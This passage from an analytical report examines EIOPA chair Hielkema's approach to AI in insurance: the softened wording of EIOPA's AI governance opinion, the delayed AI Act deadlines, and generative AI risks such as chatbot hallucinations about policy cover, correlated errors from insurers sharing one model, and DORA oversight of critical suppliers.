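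The opinion is least helpful on how to choose between ideas of fairness. An annex lists several measures, including "demographic parity", under which each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Suppose 80% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another qualify for an insurer's lowest premium, because their claims histories differ. To equalise the rates, the insurer would have to charge different prices to some people with the same history. EIOPA acknowledges that such measures can conflict with actuarial fairness, which means the same price for the same risk. It leaves insurers to adopt the measures that "best suit their business model", so an insurer could choose one that its AI system already meets.

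### Did the opinion create new requirements?

EIOPA said in its draft that it was setting no new requirements, but Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) objected that the draft's frequent use of "should" might lead people to treat supervisors' expectations as obligations. The federation wanted EIOPA to delete anything that existing law did not explicitly cover, or at least label it as a suggestion. It also called data "free of bias" unrealistic, because an insurer may discover a bias only after the model has been running. Commain, on the consumers' side, agreed that such data were often hard to obtain, but argued that beyond a certain point the insurer should abandon the system.

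DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), a law firm's summary of EIOPA's response, reports that EIOPA defended "should" as normal in guidance and denied that it implied binding obligations. Hielkema gave the same assurance in September. But EIOPA had also softened the wording it proposed in its *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025).

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
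|---|---|---|
| Bias in training data | Data are "free of bias" | Insurers make "reasonable efforts to remove biases" |
| Controls | Insurers "shall develop" measures that "ensure" responsible use | Insurers "should develop" measures that "aim to ensure" it |
| Sample list of records for riskier systems | Records that "should be kept" | Records that "could be kept" |
| Audits of results | Regular | "Where appropriate" |
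| Internal or customer-facing use | Not among the criteria for assessing impact | Among the criteria |

EIOPA did not accept all of Insurance Europe's requests. It kept the word "should" in most places. It also kept the fairness measures that the federation wanted deleted, but warned that they should be treated with caution. It did not adopt Commain's idea of a point at which an insurer must abandon a system.

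Hielkema is right in the formal sense, because EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors and cannot use it to create law. But in practice, an insurer whose supervisor expects bias monitoring will probably have to do it or explain why not. In August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to examine how the national authorities supervise AI, which gives them a reason to take the opinion seriously. Some of the opinion's expectations also go well beyond the wording of the laws behind them. For example, the directive requires insurers to give customers clear information about an insurance product, and the section on explainability uses this duty to support an expectation that insurers explain how an AI system influenced a decision about a customer. That may still be a reasonable interpretation of the directive.

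### Sixteen more months

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. This date applies to AI systems used to price life and health insurance.

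Finance Watch criticised the delay when the Commission proposed it. Euronews (2025) quoted Finance Watch's research officer Peter Norwood as saying that a person could be "charged higher insurance premiums based on predicted health status" without knowing or consenting. He gave no case in which this had happened, and insurance and data protection laws still apply during the delay. But his point about knowledge is fair, because the Act's duty to tell applicants in advance is among those insurers can now put off.

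The delay also leaves a gap in EIOPA's guidance. EIOPA excluded high-risk systems from its opinion to avoid overlap with the AI Act, when the Act's duties were a year away. The opinion tells insurers in detail what supervisors expect of AI that prices motor cover. It doesn't apply to AI that prices health cover, which lawmakers considered riskier, and the Act's duties for those systems don't start until December 2027. National supervisors can still act under Solvency II and the IDD, and might sensibly borrow from the opinion when they do.

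Since 2022, Hielkema has wanted insurance supervisors to enforce the Act, but it is also uncertain whether they will. Under the Act, national financial supervisors are meant to oversee the firms they already supervise. But Insurance Europe warned in May 2025 that some countries were likely to choose their data protection authority or another body instead. In such a country, an insurer might answer to one authority for its health-pricing model and another for its motor-pricing model, even if the same actuaries built both. In June 2026, Hielkema said that Europe should not ask firms to explain the same model to several authorities "without clear responsibilities".

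### Principles instead of detailed rules

On 2 September 2026 Hielkema questioned how the EU writes financial rules in general. She described a cycle in which lawmakers simplify the rules, a crisis leads to many new ones, and complexity builds up until lawmakers want to simplify again. She suggested instead "a more principles- and outcomes-based approach", with fewer detailed rules and more room for supervisors to judge how a principle applies to a particular firm. She admitted that this means "accepting a degree of uncertainty ex ante" (before the firm acts).

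If a rule said that premiums could vary by no more than 10% between regions, the health insurer with the region factor of 1.1 would know before it sold any policies that its model complied. If the law required only fair treatment, the insurer might sell policies for two years before a supervisor decided that the factor was a proxy for ethnic origin. It would then have to change its prices and perhaps compensate customers. But the principle of fair treatment is harder to evade. If an insurer kept within the 10% limit and recovered the difference through some other detail that varies by region, a supervisor could still object to the outcome.

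Insurers have shown little enthusiasm for this kind of uncertainty. According to DLA Piper, some respondents to the consultation on EIOPA's opinion worried about implicit obligations, while others asked for standard templates and more detailed criteria. The dispute over GLMs is about a broad definition that leaves firms unsure how it applies to them, and Hielkema has asked for more clarity in advance on that issue. In June she also said the insurance sector needs "clarity, stability and predictability", although she was arguing against reopening Solvency II.

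Her proposal would also make differences between national supervisors matter more. If an insurer sells the same health policy in two countries, one supervisor could accept its region factor and the other reject it. Hielkema's answer is closer coordination through EIOPA, and she told the actuaries in June that simplification must not move the burden "from the European level to twenty-seven national levels". Principles-based rules would make that shift harder to avoid, because each national supervisor would have more to interpret.

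## How did generative AI change what she warns about?

Hielkema spoke about AI governance on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT was released, but did not mention it or generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). She warned then that models used to assess customers might be biased or impossible to explain. By 2026 she was also worried about models generating false information, and about many insurers depending on the same models.

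EIOPA publicly reacted to generative AI before its chair did. EIOPA's *Harnessing the benefits and managing the risks of digitalisation in insurance* (2023), a magazine article with no named author, noted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had "taken centre stage" that year, as the metaverse had the year before. EIOPA expected effects on marketing, advice and claims management. It also warned of "concentration and contagion risks" from dependence on big IT suppliers, but didn't connect that warning to language models.

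Two of Hielkema's speeches the following year raised older worries and did not mention generative AI. In May, Hielkema (2024) said in *Outlook in Regulation and Supervision* that AI was speeding up the trend towards more accurate and personalised data. She wondered whether insurers could use health data to understand a risk without letting it affect the price. In November, Hielkema (2024) warned in *Smarter, Simpler, Stronger* that AI tools might inadvertently favour certain groups.

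In London in March 2025, Hielkema said that ChatGPT and the spread of language models had "supercharged" insurers' adoption of AI, but she named no risks specific to them. Three weeks later, EIOPA's *From "Traditional AI" to "Generative AI"* (2025) named two developments to watch. Insurers might come to rely on fewer outside suppliers, and "agentic" systems might act with little or no human intervention. Hielkema added hallucinations (plausible but false output), misuse and explainability in September 2025. She first raised supplier dependence and agentic systems in her speeches in April 2026, a year after EIOPA's article. Her warnings about generative AI therefore followed work EIOPA had already published, and she added them to her older concerns about bias and exclusion.

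### What the 65% figure counts

Her main evidence on generative AI is EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which 347 insurers in 25 countries answered. These insurers collect an estimated 80% of EU insurance premiums, according to iason's regulatory briefing *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Among them, 65% were already using generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Most were still running trials.

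Insurers mainly wanted to save time and money. In its summary of the results, EIOPA (2026) listed uses such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, drafting emails and contracts, and writing code. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts 957 uses, of which 64% were internal and 36% were customer-facing. In Vienna, Hielkema treated the 36% as a share of firms, saying that more than a third were developing tools for customers. DLA Piper's reading is more likely, since the two percentages add up to 100. The roughly 345 customer-facing uses could have come from well over a third of the firms or from fewer.

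The survey was also getting old when she last cited it. EIOPA launched it in May 2025, and Hielkema had preliminary results that September. When she cited the 65% a year later, she introduced it by saying that AI was moving "from experimentation into established use" across finance. Most of the firms behind the figure were experimenting when EIOPA surveyed them, though her description may well have been true by the time she gave it.

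The EIOPA adoption figures in her speeches, a third of insurers and later two-thirds, measure different things, so they don't show that adoption doubled.

| EIOPA's study | Whose use it measured | What counted | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 review | Motor and health insurers | AI | About a third |
| 2024 report | Non-life and life insurers, separately | AI, mostly older machine learning | 50% of non-life, 24% of life |
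| 2025 survey, published in 2026 | All insurers together | Generative AI only | 65% |

An insurer that has used machine learning to look for fraud since 2018 and has never tried a chatbot would count as a user in the 2024 report but not in the 2025 survey. A life insurer that started testing a tool for drafting emails in 2025 would count only in the latest survey. The 65% could therefore include many firms that use AI for nothing important, and it leaves out some that have depended on it for years. EIOPA (2025) chose the narrower subject to find out how insurers were adopting and governing the new technology.

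EIOPA found that 49% of insurers had a policy on AI, up from a quarter in 2023. Among insurers using generative AI, the share was almost 70% (Mitton and Smith, 2026, *Generative AI EU Market Survey*).

### "Yes, you're covered"

Insurers in the survey mentioned hallucination more than any other risk. In Vienna, Hielkema gave the example of a customer who asks a chatbot whether her policy covers a certain type of damage. The chatbot immediately gives a clear and reassuring yes, and the customer believes it, but the answer is wrong.

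A language model can make this mistake because it produces text that is likely to follow from the question. Suppose the customer asks whether she is covered for water in her cellar. Many household policies cover water damage, so "yes" is a likely answer, but her policy excludes groundwater. An insurer can reduce the risk by having the system first find the relevant policy documents and give them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and 38% of insurers in the survey used it, according to DLA Piper. Another 21% retrained models on their own data, and 27% did neither. Retrieval doesn't remove the risk, because the system may find the general terms and miss an exclusion in the customer's own policy.

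Hielkema does not say who should bear the loss, and it probably depends on when the customer asked the chatbot. Suppose the groundwater causes €8,000 of damage. If the customer asked before buying the policy, and would otherwise have chosen one that covered groundwater, the wrong answer cost her €8,000 of cover. She could then argue that the insurer had breached the IDD. If she asked after the flood, the chatbot did not cause the damage, but it might have led her to pay for the full €8,000 repair when she would otherwise have settled for a €5,000 one. She could then blame it for only the extra €3,000.

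In both cases the customer is likely to bear the loss at first. The insurer can cite the exclusion and reject the claim, leaving the customer to complain or sue. The customer will need to prove what the chatbot said, and the insurer may have the only record. Mitton and Smith list logging questions and answers, mainly as an audit trail, among the controls insurers use, but the log could also be the customer's best evidence. If the insurer does pay, its contract with the chatbot's supplier will largely determine whether it can recover the money.

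The opposite mistake may be harder to detect. If the chatbot wrongly says the policy doesn't cover the damage, the customer may never make a claim. There is then no rejected claim or complaint to review, and the customer loses the €8,000 the insurer owed her.

With an agent, a wrong answer could directly become a wrong decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer she is covered, a claims handler can still notice the exclusion before the insurer pays, but an agent with authority to settle claims could pay or refuse the claim itself. Only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey involved agents. Most of these were at an early stage, and 49 were customer-facing. Insurers expected wider use within three to five years, including in claims and underwriting. For now, Mitton and Smith think using agents outside tightly controlled situations would be "a very bold choice" compared with the rest of the market.

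### Twenty insurers with one model

Most insurers use language models trained by other companies, either by buying finished tools or by building their own applications on top of the models. In April 2026 Hielkema said that disruptions or changes to these models could affect the whole industry. In September she said more generally that "scale changes the nature of risk." If many insurers rely on the same model, cloud provider or data source, one weakness can produce "correlated errors" across the market. For example, a defective update could affect pricing or claims at several insurers at once.

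Suppose 20 insurers each face a 5% chance of a serious model error in any year. If they use separate models that fail independently, an average of one insurer a year will have an error (20 × 0.05). No insurer will have one in about 36% of years, and five or more will have one in the same year only about once in 400 years. If all 20 use the same model and any error affects every one of them, all 20 will have an error in 5% of years and none will in the rest. The average is still one insurer a year, so a supervisor who looked only at the average would see no difference.

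The difference matters to customers because they often protect themselves by going to another insurer. If one insurer's model wrongly refuses a driver, another insurer may accept her, but if all 20 use the same model, they will all refuse her. Hielkema makes this point about bias, which she says can "exclude consumers at scale". If the shared model failed, all 20 insurers would also need the same specialists at the same time to correct thousands of decisions, and their supervisors would have to deal with all of them at once.

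The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. DLA Piper reports that insurers tend to build their own applications for core processes, even when they use someone else's model. If two insurers use the same model but give it different documents and have different staff checking the results, one may catch a fault that the other misses. A large supplier may also make fewer mistakes than 20 insurers working alone. If sharing a model cuts the chance of a serious error from 5% to 1%, the average falls to one insurer failure every five years, although all 20 insurers still fail together when an error occurs. Hielkema gave no figures on how many insurers share a model, so it's hard to know how close Europe is to the extreme case.

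In 2024, a faulty update from one company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers around the world. The failure was obvious because the computers stopped working. But if an update made a claims model undervalue every damaged car by 10%, the payouts would continue, and it might take months for anyone to notice.

Hielkema also worries about "vendor lock-in". An insurer that has built ten applications around one model would have to adapt and retest all ten before switching. This makes it harder to leave a supplier whose model has become worse or more expensive.

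### The nineteen critical suppliers

In September 2026 Hielkema said that the EU already had "strong foundations" for dealing with this, including DORA and the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and should concentrate on implementing them. She did not ask for new laws. DORA is the more direct remedy because it provides for oversight of critical suppliers.

EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities markets decided which technology suppliers were critical. They started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether firms relied on it for critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis'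 *DORA* (2025) describes a mixture of cloud companies, data centres, network providers and financial technology specialists. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP among them.

Among these companies, Google develops its own AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to models through their cloud services. But Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which specialise in developing models, were still not on the list in December 2026. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable.

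An insurer may not have a contract with the company that made its model. It might buy claims software from one firm, which rents a model from a second and runs it on a third firm's cloud. The cloud provider may be under European oversight while the model's maker is not. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must consider these indirect dependencies, and that direct oversight of a supplier does not replace the firms' own duties.

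DORA's reach over American companies is uncertain too. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that the authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The authorities can request information, inspect suppliers, make recommendations and, in certain circumstances, impose financial penalties.

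Even if every model developer were added to the list, DORA would address only part of Hielkema's concern. The authorities check whether a supplier manages its technology risks well enough to keep its services resilient. These checks should help with a defective update, because the authorities can ask how the supplier tests updates and how quickly it can reverse one. They are much less suited to a model that runs without technical faults but misreads an exclusion for groundwater. Designating a supplier as critical also doesn't reduce the number of insurers that depend on it.

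### Supervisors and their own AI

Hielkema thinks supervisors should use AI themselves. In Vienna she said they could not talk about overseeing innovation if they were unwilling to "innovate our own practices". EIOPA's strategy for 2030 involves using AI to spot risks earlier and automating routine work, so that staff have more time for questions that need human judgement. It also involves standardising the reports insurers submit, which makes firms easier to compare.

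This could help with correlated errors. Suppose six insurers in four countries start rejecting more water-damage claims in the same week. Each national supervisor might see only one or two of them and suspect bad weather or a change in policy terms. A system that compared reports from all four countries could show that the six had the same supplier, if insurers reported rejections often enough and named the models they used.

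The work she says EIOPA has done so far is mostly preparation. It trains national supervisors in generative AI, partly through the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy, which the European Commission and the European supervisory authorities launched with the Florence School of Banking and Finance in 2022. It holds industry roundtables on the AI Act and works with the Commission's AI Office on what the Act means for insurance. In June 2025 it brought start-ups and other specialists together to develop AI-based pension products. Hielkema also stressed the need for good IT systems and data governance, and she thought AI-powered supervision was unlikely without them.

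These steps are sensible, but none is an AI system that examines insurers. In 2023 EIOPA wrote that tools like ChatGPT could "potentially" support supervisors, and in September 2026 Hielkema was still describing what AI "can" do for them. She has not discussed whether supervisors should avoid the models that insurers use. A supervisor who checked rejected claims with the same model that had rejected them might repeat its misreading of the groundwater exclusion and find nothing wrong.
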